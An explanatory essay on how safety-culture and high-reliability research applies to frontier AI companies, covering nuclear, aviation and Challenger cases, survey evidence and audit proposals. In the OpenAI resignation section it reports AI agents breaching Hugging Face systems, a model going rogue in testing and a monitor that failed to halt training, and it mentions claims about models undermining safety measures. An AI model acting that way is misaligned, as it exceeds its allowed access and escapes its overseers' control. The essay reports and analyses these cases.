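# Applying safety-culture research to frontier AI developers

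## What is safety culture, and does it prevent accidents?

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities, habits and expectations that determines how much attention an organisation gives to safety. People who do dangerous work repeatedly have to weigh safety against a schedule or a budget, usually with no inspector present, and which they put first depends on their culture. The idea began in nuclear power and has spread to aviation, the chemical industry and hospitals. It is now discussed in relation to companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a failure there could harm many people at once. Interest also comes from a 2018 note by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who proposed that organisations using AI for high-risk work should operate like the most reliable organisations that do hazardous work.

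The idea of safety culture grew out of two reactor accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led sociologists to study how organisations produce disasters. The safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl and expanded on it in 1988 (IAEA, 1998). The group later devoted a full report to the subject, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as a basis for judging whether a plant's culture works. The agency's current definition, in the IAEA's *Safety culture*, is an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

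That definition does not include a way to observe safety culture. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) uses the psychologist Edgar Schein's division of culture into visible artefacts, stated values and shared assumptions. The assumptions matter most, but people take them so much for granted that they struggle to put them into words. Researchers therefore usually measure safety climate, meaning what employees say in surveys about how their workplace treats safety. These surveys capture only part of the culture, and response rates can be low. When the US aviation regulator's safety office surveyed its own staff in 2023, 37% replied.

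### The organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations where disasters would be expected but had not happened, rather than the accidents that researchers usually studied. They came to call these high-reliability organisations (HROs), meaning organisations that run hazardous, complex technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* lists the first three as the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. (An early article by the team lists the electricity grid of Diablo Canyon's operator instead of the plant.) Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, soon joined the team.

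*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft carriers whose crews are young, largely inexperienced, and almost completely replaced about every forty months. No manual covers the whole operation, and probably nobody in the Navy knows every task in it. The operation depends on constant training, with nearly everyone aboard teaching one job while learning another. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

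In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reduced this kind of observation to five traits, which The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises. The first is preoccupation with failure, which means treating any lapse as a symptom of something wrong in the system. The standard example is a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded every aircraft. The second is reluctance to simplify. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* says that staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had so far neither experienced nor deduced every way the plant could fail.

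Sensitivity to operations means keeping track of what is happening now. On an aircraft carrier, the gear that stops a landing jet has four engines, and crews set each one by hand for the incoming aircraft. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening in on the settings, and the experienced ones listen for departures from routine more than for the words themselves. USS Enterprise recorded its 250,000th landing in April 1987, after about a million of these settings, and Rochlin and his co-authors found no recorded case in which a wrong setting had caused the loss of an aircraft.

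A commitment to resilience means being able to cope with surprises. Space is tight on an aircraft carrier, so the Navy cannot add spare departments. Instead, most officers know several jobs besides their own, and every task in the combat centre has a backup somewhere on the carrier or among its escorts.

The fifth trait was first called "underspecification of structures". Weick and Sutcliffe later restated it as deference to expertise, meaning that decisions move to whoever has the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger. A sailor who is wrong may face a review but no penalty. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2007), Weick and Sutcliffe say the first three traits help an organisation anticipate trouble and the last two help contain it.

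This is a persuasive description, but it is weak evidence that the five traits prevent accidents because, as Roberts concedes, most HRO research "selects on the dependent variable". Researchers pick organisations that have good records, or ought to have them, and then look at what those organisations do. A firm with the same habits and a terrible record would never enter the sample. The Berkeley team also saw only parts of each organisation, and only after many years of slow improvement. That long history is one reason to doubt that a company can simply install such a culture. Roberts accepts that some of what the team observed was probably left over from earlier times and no longer served any purpose.

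### How careful organisations still fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already reached a gloomier conclusion in a 1984 book that grew from a study of Three Mile Island. His normal accident theory holds that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) explains the theory through two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways operators cannot easily see or predict. It has tight coupling when its processes cannot be delayed, must happen in a fixed order and have little slack, so trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. A broken machine on an assembly line stops the next station for a reason everyone can see, but one failed component in a reactor can disturb several subsystems at once. Engineers can add a backup for any single failure, but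 small failures that coincide can combine in a way nobody planned for and spread before operators understand what is happening.

Critics have attacked Perrow's classification of systems more than his logic. Marais, Dulac and Leveson, whom Roberto cites, point out that the designers of US air traffic control deliberately coupled it loosely so that trouble in one sector stays there, even though commercial aviation seems to fit the description of a system prone to normal accidents. Scott Snook, who studied the 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, argued that coupling changes with the situation, so a system that is loosely coupled on most days can be tightly coupled when something goes wrong. Weick and his co-authors went further and claimed that the five traits directly counter Perrow's two dangers, because alert people understand more of the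 complexity and can interrupt a chain of failures.

It is hard to see what evidence would settle this, because a long clean record is consistent with both HRO theory and a dangerous system that has not yet had an accident. Even the carriers have had serious errors. Experienced personnel told the Berkeley team that the whole fleet had made perhaps six or seven over twenty years in setting the arresting gear, the machinery that stops a landing jet. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay that draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of the two schools, leaves open whether the HRO ideal is "more chimera than reality".

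Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, described an accident that took years to develop, whereas Perrow's happen fast. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986 because the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed. All seven crew members died. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and that it was 36°F (2°C) at lift-off. The engineers' managers had overruled them under pressure from NASA. A presidential commission blamed managers who had put the schedule ahead of safety.

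Vaughan studied the records in the National Archives and reached a different account. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) writes that the critical decision came years earlier, when engineers who had expected no damage to the O-rings found some and judged it acceptable because a second ring stood behind the first. That judgement became the precedent for the next one. When a few flights without damage followed a damaged one, the problem seemed solved. The worst damage up to then came in January 1985, after three nights at around 20°F (−7°C), but the engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and thought such weather unlikely to return, so nobody hurried to collect temperature data. By the middle of 1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, and even this reassured the engineers because they had predicted it. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in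 which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed.

Vaughan's findings suggest that an organisation can have a bad safety culture without breaking its rules. The commission had said that managers violated the rules on passing information upwards. Vaughan found that they had followed every NASA launch rule, and that the engineers who protested on the last night had been recommending launches for years. NASA's engineering tradition demanded quantitative proof. On the eve of the launch the objectors had a well-founded worry but little data, and nearly all the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed. A rigorous standard therefore worked against the people who were right. NASA did not retain the lesson. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after a long history of foam striking the craft at launch, and the investigators found the same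 pattern.

### A ladder from bad to good

The most popular way for managers to judge where their own organisation stands is to place it on a ranked scale. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information, and *Generative organizational culture*, from DORA, a research programme on software teams, reproduces them. A "pathological" organisation punishes people who bring bad news, a "bureaucratic" one neglects them, and a "generative" one trains them to bring it.

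*Methodology for the Determination of a Process Safety Culture Index* describes the five rungs of Patrick Hudson's 2003 version of the ladder. At the bottom, the pathological firm cares about business goals and about not getting caught by the regulator. The reactive firm takes safety seriously but acts only after an incident. The calculative firm has management systems and gathers a lot of data because management demands it. At the proactive rung, the workforce begins to take the initiative, and at the generative rung, people at every level take part and treat safety as an inherent part of the business. NASA before Challenger, with its rigid procedures and extensive launch paperwork, would probably have scored as calculative, two rungs above the bottom. The ladder only describes firms, so the assumption that those on higher rungs have fewer accidents needs separate evidence.

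### Do survey scores predict injuries?

The best numbers come from ordinary workplaces. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pools the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. It includes only studies that made clear whether the injuries came before or after the climate survey, and it corrects for sampling error and unreliable questionnaires. In the table, a negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries. Zero would mean no relation, and −1 a perfect negative one.

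| Order of events | Whose climate | Results pooled | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, then injuries | Work group or site | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |
| Injuries, then survey | Work group or site | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |
| Injuries, then survey | Individual worker | 32 | 16,011 | −0.16 |

The two smaller samples probably count groups, not workers (and the paper's method section gives 458 for the first). A correlation of −0.24 means that climate scores account for about 6% of the variation in later injuries. That is modest, but injuries are rare and partly a matter of luck, so no survey could predict them closely. The link also varied a great deal between settings, with an estimated range from −0.65 to +0.18. Workers' belief that management was committed to safety was more strongly linked to fewer later injuries than the overall score was, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range entirely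 below zero.

The second row of the table complicates the claim that safety culture prevents accidents. Workers who have seen a colleague hurt tend to think less of their employer's safety practices, so a survey taken after an accident partly reflects the accident. Many older studies compared surveys with past injuries and treated the result as the effect of climate. Beus and colleagues found that the link from injuries to later climate was slightly stronger than the link from climate to later injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite but did not separate groups from individuals, so it is unsettled which link is stronger. Either way, a study that ignores the order of events proves little. Even measuring climate before injuries does not establish cause, because something else, such as a new manager or worn-out equipment, could lower the scores and raise injuries.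 *Enhancing hospital safety*, a 2025 study, reports a strong link between climate and safety performance but calls for more research to establish causality.

Underreporting also distorts injury counts. A US government audit suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, often because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. The management scholar Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff felt free to admit them. If a good climate also leads workers to report more injuries, the true link between climate and safety may be stronger than −0.24.

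These results provide little evidence about disasters. Only two of the eleven forward-looking results were limited to injuries that needed more than first aid, and their average correlation was −0.08, from a sample of 50, which is too small to support any conclusion. Reactor meltdowns and shuttle losses are far too rare to study this way, so the claim that culture prevents them still rests on the studies of aircraft carriers and control rooms and on the accident inquiries.

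## Can an AI company build the safety culture of a nuclear plant or an airline?

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), one of the earliest attempts to apply research on high-reliability organisations (HROs) to AI, looks mainly at organisations that use the technology, such as navies and police forces. It argues that because every AI system is deployed by a human organisation, the people and the software together must work as an HRO wherever mistakes could be catastrophic. One precedent is the US Navy's Aegis cruisers, which carry an automated defence system. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which Dietterich cites, the Navy adopted HRO practices on these ships after one of them accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard.

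Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. It helped them catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. A police force could tolerate that error rate if officers checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes. The same software would be dangerous in a body camera, because an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm.

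Dietterich also wanted AI systems to watch their human colleagues for complacency and hubris, and to have the power to halt operations. This makes sense if the software is the reliable part, but at a company training a new model, the model is the hazard because nobody knows yet how it will behave.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, treats organisational failure at AI developers as a source of catastrophe in its own right, because a company with good intentions and no competitors could still have an accident. One of its examples comes from OpenAI, where researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The model learned overnight to produce offensive text instead of pleasant text, and nobody stopped it.

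Even a company that wants to be careful may struggle to get its staff to cooperate. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon, examines this problem in a plan to use each AI system, under tight control, to help make the next one safe. The plan requires people to accept restrictions that slow their work. Raemon worries that staff learn to ignore rules that seem to slow them down for no good reason. One suggested remedy is to separate the rules that matter from those that exist to protect the institution from blame. Raemon thinks that using pointless rules to slow AI development could only work as regulation from outside and would not build a culture within a company, but sees why the idea might appeal to someone who wants a slowdown.

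### What AI companies lack

David Manheim, who studies AI risk and policy, detailed the difficulties in a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*. Manheim starts from the claim that most other safety measures depend on culture. Audits and rules help people who care about safety do better, but people who don't care treat them as a formality or look for ways round them, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests.

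Safety cultures usually rest on agreement about the danger. Everyone at an airline knows what a crash is and wants to prevent one, but people in AI disagree about what the accident would be, even when they draw on the same safety research. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Chernobyl and Challenger to argue for better safety practice in AI, yet rejects the whole question of existential risk from AI as a distraction. One of its examples is a healthcare model that used past spending to measure how ill patients were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the US health system spends less. An engineer worried about this kind of harm and one worried about losing control of an AI system would look for different warning signs.

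People also pay more attention to dangers they face regularly. A sailor on a flight deck works a few metres from aircraft that could kill them. Manheim argues that most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people other than those responsible, so an engineer can go years without being reminded of them.

Older industries use routines such as checklists and drills to keep people attentive to safety. Manheim thinks these routines suit current, known dangers but not most AI risks. That seems too pessimistic for at least some risks. Kroll and colleagues describe the premortem, in which a team assumes its project has failed and lists the reasons, which lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. They also describe "chaos engineering", in which operators deliberately break parts of a running service to practise recovering it. A company can do both before it has had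 a serious accident. But both depend on somebody imagining the failure first, so they help less with the surprises that worry Manheim most.

An AI company also starts with habits that are hard to change. It takes some from universities, where openness is the norm and few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and others from start-ups, which want to move fast and break things. Manheim adds that companies are not hiring people who care about safety culture. Managers who want to put safety first will not succeed if most of their staff don't share that priority.

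Manheim's point about money is more open to dispute. He argues that AI companies put profit first, whereas everyone at airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals understands that a safety problem stops everything. But commercial pressure causes accidents in those industries too. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX. The company told regulators that the subsystem's record on a military tanker was enough evidence, although the version on the new aircraft differed in important ways and nobody told the pilots. After two fatal crashes, the aircraft was grounded for well over a year, the kind of penalty that gives an aviation company a financial reason to be careful.

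### Can audits create the culture they depend on?

Since routine will not reinforce a safety culture, Manheim proposes other ways to do it. Companies can use formal risk analysis to look for dangers that have not appeared yet, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its flaws. They can also submit to audits. But Manheim says that audits turn into box-ticking without a safety culture, so it seems circular to expect them to help create one.

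An audit that only the company reads is caught in this circle, because its value depends on whether managers want to know the answer. An audit with a public result can work even if the company does not care. Once customers, regulators and job applicants all know that a company is careless, and know that the others know it too, its carelessness begins to harm the company. Manheim sees some near-term promise in audits of this kind. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that audits and documentation are powerful because they give information to institutions that can use it. For a public audit to work this way, the auditor needs real access, the company must not have written the test, and somebody outside must be able to act on a bad result. If the company picks its own auditor and decides what to publish, the audit's value still depends on whether managers want to know the answer.

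Manheim and several co-authors argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025) that producing more audit standards can do harm, because AI changes quickly and companies can ignore a growing number of inconsistent documents. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods, and they expect it to promote a culture of safety. A board would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient standard, but someone, probably a government, would still have to compel access and act on what auditors find.

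It is also disputed whether the original model worked. Manheim treats the reforms that followed Three Mile Island as a prototype for building safety culture across an industry. A reader objected that the two worst reactor accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, both came later. Both are rated level 7, the highest on the international scale for nuclear accidents, while Three Mile Island is rated level 5. The reader suspected that the industry had adopted minimum criteria instead of a safety culture, and that operators then aimed only to meet them. Manheim replied by pointing to an article in *The Nation* about the rise and fall of nuclear safety culture after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the reforms took hold and then decayed.

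Chernobyl is weak evidence against those reforms, because they were American and the reactor was Soviet. Kroll and colleagues describe a Soviet industry under orders from the Politburo to build plants faster. On the night of the accident, operators ran a safety test many hours late because nearby factories had needed the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The 2011 Fukushima accident is harder to dismiss, because it happened twenty years after the IAEA had devoted a full report to safety culture. An industry can have an official doctrine of safety culture for decades and still have a catastrophic accident, so publishing a similar doctrine is little evidence that an AI company is safe.

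### Why a company cannot install a culture

Kroll and colleagues think the AI industry is repeating mistakes that accident researchers identified long ago. They group these mistakes into six "unlearned lessons".

| Unlearned lesson | Example from an earlier failure | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Challenger, where NASA lost track of the safe temperature range | Companies treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
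| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers have no veto over a release |
| Permanent rush | The submarine USS Scorpion, lost after the Navy cut safety work from an overhaul | Companies cite an "AI race", and test versions become infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters and guard models instead of governing the whole system |
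| Passing the blame down | A fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018 | A "human in the loop" takes responsibility for the machine's mistakes |

The bank is the least familiar of these cases and perhaps the closest to an AI company's situation, because it had an internal team whose job was to look for danger. Such a team can correctly identify a danger, but the company can still fail if bad news is unwelcome. The bank's team ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by its depositors destroyed it.

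The list has the opposite weakness to the HRO studies. Kroll and colleagues start from known failures, so they leave out companies that rush and hide bad news but never have a disaster. The list shows how accidents can happen, but it is little help in estimating how often these habits lead to one.

Kroll and colleagues warn managers against trying to correct each fault in the table with a new procedure. They follow the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. In their view, culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but people still have to take those actions. Whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a delay or a loss for the sake of safety.

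Experiments on teams have found that appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when the others know that the dissent is a formality. Kroll and colleagues argue that a critic inside a company needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision, and that without these the company only appears to scrutinise itself. Their extreme case is the Challenger launch, which engineers repeatedly warned against because of the cold but could not stop. Vaughan's account is less favourable to the engineers, who had little data, but in both accounts the chance to object was not enough. NASA would have needed a rule, agreed beforehand, that an unresolved doubt stops the launch.

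Software companies have built something like this for a different purpose. Large technology platforms employ site reliability engineers to keep services running, and these engineers use an error budget. The company decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate, and when a service exceeds that limit, delaying new features becomes acceptable despite the drawbacks. Executives can often override the rule, but the engineers' culture deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written inquiry afterwards. Google staff who had previously worked in safety-critical industries recognised several practices from those industries, including disaster drills and thorough reviews of failures.

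This is good evidence that a fast-moving software company can learn to delay a launch. According to Kroll and colleagues, it worked because engineers persuaded leaders to value a long-term reputation for reliability over the short-term pressure to ship. An outage loses the company money and customers, so the company shares its engineers' interest in preventing one. Many AI harms, however, fall on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, pressure for safety has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

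### The dispute over learning by release

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central charge that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable.

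Perrow would make the first half of that charge against any complex, tightly coupled system, not just OpenAI's, however carefully people run it. Robinson's case therefore depends on the growing scale of the failures, and the essay cites an incident in which OpenAI's own agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese retelling of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), adds that in a later incident the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and that someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. By contrast, any sailor on an aircraft carrier who sees a danger can stop flight operations at once.

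Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson thinks companies could learn this from people who already know how to do it. Robinson's essay reportedly says that in three and a half years Robinson never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down, which supports Manheim's complaint about hiring, at least at one company.

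Reports of the essay differ on whether Robinson mainly wants a new culture or new laws. The Ukrainian report *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) says Robinson urges looking beyond particular rules or laws to the companies' culture, whose faults Robinson traces to Silicon Valley in general. *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), which draws on a later interview, takes the basic argument to be that government must regulate advanced AI much as it does nuclear power or aviation. The two positions are compatible if outside pressure makes companies change their habits, as Kroll and colleagues argue.

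OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. There was some recent evidence that it holds models back. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. The failed tests evidently influenced that decision, but it is harder to know whether an employee's concerns could have had the same effect without them.

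OpenAI had earlier made its general case for iterative deployment in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, and it thought the only sensible course was to rehearse for that jump. So in 2019 it held back GPT-2, an early language model, out of concern about malicious uses. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

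This argument is stronger than Robinson's phrase "trial and error" suggests. Releasing models gives staff regular experience of real failures, most of them small, and Manheim says AI developers lack this experience. A company that kept its models in the laboratory might have its first serious failure with a far more powerful system and no practice in handling one. The older industries also learned from failures, and people in aviation say that their checklists "are written in blood", meaning that they came from fatal accidents.

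But learning by release works only if each system resembles the next and if the company, and everyone else, can recover from each failure. HROs do not assume this. As Dietterich describes them, they believe some failures are too rare for anyone to learn from experience how to handle them, so they study every near miss. Learning by release also does not prevent failures that happen before release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) says Robinson's essay cites OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, which a slower launch schedule would not by itself have prevented. According to 新智元, Robinson also quotes Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, on the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If Christiano is right, OpenAI could not count on a later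 release to correct the mistake.

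## What do safety-critical engineers say AI companies get wrong?

Safety-critical engineers work on systems whose failure can kill people or cause major damage, such as flight controls and reactor protection systems. They have to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it, rather than release it and learn from its use. Some of them have examined how AI companies argue that their models are safe, and they think the companies leave out most of the argument.

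*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how aviation engineers justify the safety of a system such as an autopilot. They first describe its environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the sensors, and what it must do, such as hold a set altitude. Then they look for hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. They write safety requirements that deal with each hazard and set a tolerable failure rate. The worst failures must be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of that type. Each remedy can add a hazard of its own (a fire suppression system can also fail), so the engineers repeat the analysis until the results stop changing.

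Only then do they specify how the autopilot will work, build it and verify that it meets the requirements. They bring all this together in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders can challenge the argument before the aircraft enters service.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. The failures come earlier, when engineers miss a hazard or write a requirement that does not cover it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, nobody dealt properly with the possibility that a single sensor would fail. The AI safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby had seen by 2024 focused instead on testing a finished model and then adjusting it.

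### A system can do what its makers want and still cause harm

Heidy Khlaaf, who led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to nuclear plants, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers confuse safety with value alignment, the aim of making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She worked at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, while it was developing ways to assess the risks of its Codex coding tool (AI Now Institute, *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*), and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist.

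Safety-critical engineers treat value alignment as a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. They use "safety" to mean preventing the system from harming its surroundings, including when it does exactly what people want. For a self-driving car, taking the passenger to the right address is a system requirement, and not hitting anything on the way is a separate safety requirement.

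An alignment researcher could answer that human values include not running people over, so a properly aligned car would be safe. Khlaaf replies that even a well-intentioned specification produces harms nobody foresaw, especially in a system this complex, so someone still has to look for them separately. That seems right, but alignment research is still part of safety. The possibility that a model might pursue a goal nobody gave it is a hazard by Khlaaf's own definition, so a hazard analysis should include it.

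Her other main criticism is that general-purpose models have no operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work and its developer claims it is safe. The idea comes from self-driving cars. Tests on a highway in clear weather are little evidence of how safely a car will drive on city streets or in snow. A company that sells one model for legal research, medical questions and military planning has set no such limits, so there are too many possible hazards to manage. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by approving a particular design against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

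Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors describe the use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data. They work through combinations of these, list the hazards and rate each one by severity and frequency. Then they add remedies and rate the hazards again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk remains.

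One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies skin cancer. Its training data under-represents some groups, so it may miss cancers on darker skin. She rates the hazard "critical", the second worst of four severity levels, and "probable", the second highest of five frequency levels.

Khlaaf's method does not estimate how likely each harm is. She says this is beyond the paper's scope, and that estimating failure probabilities for AI remains an open problem. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but the design of a machine-learning model determines only how it learns, not what it learns. So although her method can uncover hazards that a general test would miss, it cannot yet show that they are rare enough to accept.

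### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss who sets the tolerable level of risk, starting with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found formal risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept it.

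Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now help set safety targets as well as argue that their systems meet them. They call this "safety revisionism", in which companies keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change its meaning. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets an existing threshold, but Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the target. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise what the companies call affirmative cases, which argue that a model will not try on its own to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. These claims have no numerical threshold and don't define "undermine" or "catastrophe", so it is hard to say what evidence would refute them.

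They worry that a military buyer will see familiar words and assume the usual rigour behind them. Lower military standards could then spread to policing and energy, because civilian and military standards influence each other. They also think the new meaning makes safety easier to dismiss. US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants", not by "hand-wringing about safety". Power plants are reliable partly because of the kind of safety engineering he seemed to dismiss.

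Anyone can check the complaint about words by comparing the definitions. There is less evidence that the new words have lowered an actual threshold. The closest example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to determine how to evaluate AI models for military use. It tested general capabilities instead of following traditional defence practice, and it ended when the department created a unit for rapid experimentation. This shows that a military body used weaker methods, but not that it did so because of the companies' vocabulary.

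In a September 2026 article for *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute summarises, Khlaaf argues that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as banks and airlines do.

### How far can anyone trust an AI component?

Bloomfield and Rushby organise their critique around four questions. One is "What is the system?", and they answer that it includes the people who use it and the setting they use it in. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. It is therefore a mistake to call a language model safe or unsafe on its own.

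"How good does it have to be?" is partly a political question, because people tolerate some risks more than others. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. They add that a minor harm can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

Safety-critical engineers also argue that a system that could kill many people needs different engineering methods, because trying harder with ordinary ones is not enough. Aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, a rate far outside anyone's personal experience.

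An AI component by itself deserves very little trust. Nobody understands in detail how a learned model works, so developers have to test it from the outside. Bloomfield and Rushby say such tests "deliver very low confidence".

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

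Many industries grade protective systems by safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often a system may fail when it is needed. The table lists the limits for each level, taken from Khlaaf and Myers West, and the aviation target, with the 3/n rule applied to both.

| Standard | Failure rate must be below | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 trials |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 trials |
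| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 trials |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 trials |
| Catastrophic failure in aviation | 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. An AI company has an advantage because it can copy its model, and a million copies running at once would finish in about four months. For software, 30,000 trials is a modest number. But the rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to a thousand, and a user who hunts for a weakness doesn't behave like a randomly chosen user. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials. If the company retrains the model, the old trials are evidence about a different system.

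Aviation engineers support their one-in-a-billion claims by examining the design as well as testing, because a good argument from design can cover cases that no test reaches. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil reactor might explode like a nuclear bomb. The core does not contain enough fissile material for that, which is a better reason to dismiss the fear than any estimate of probability.

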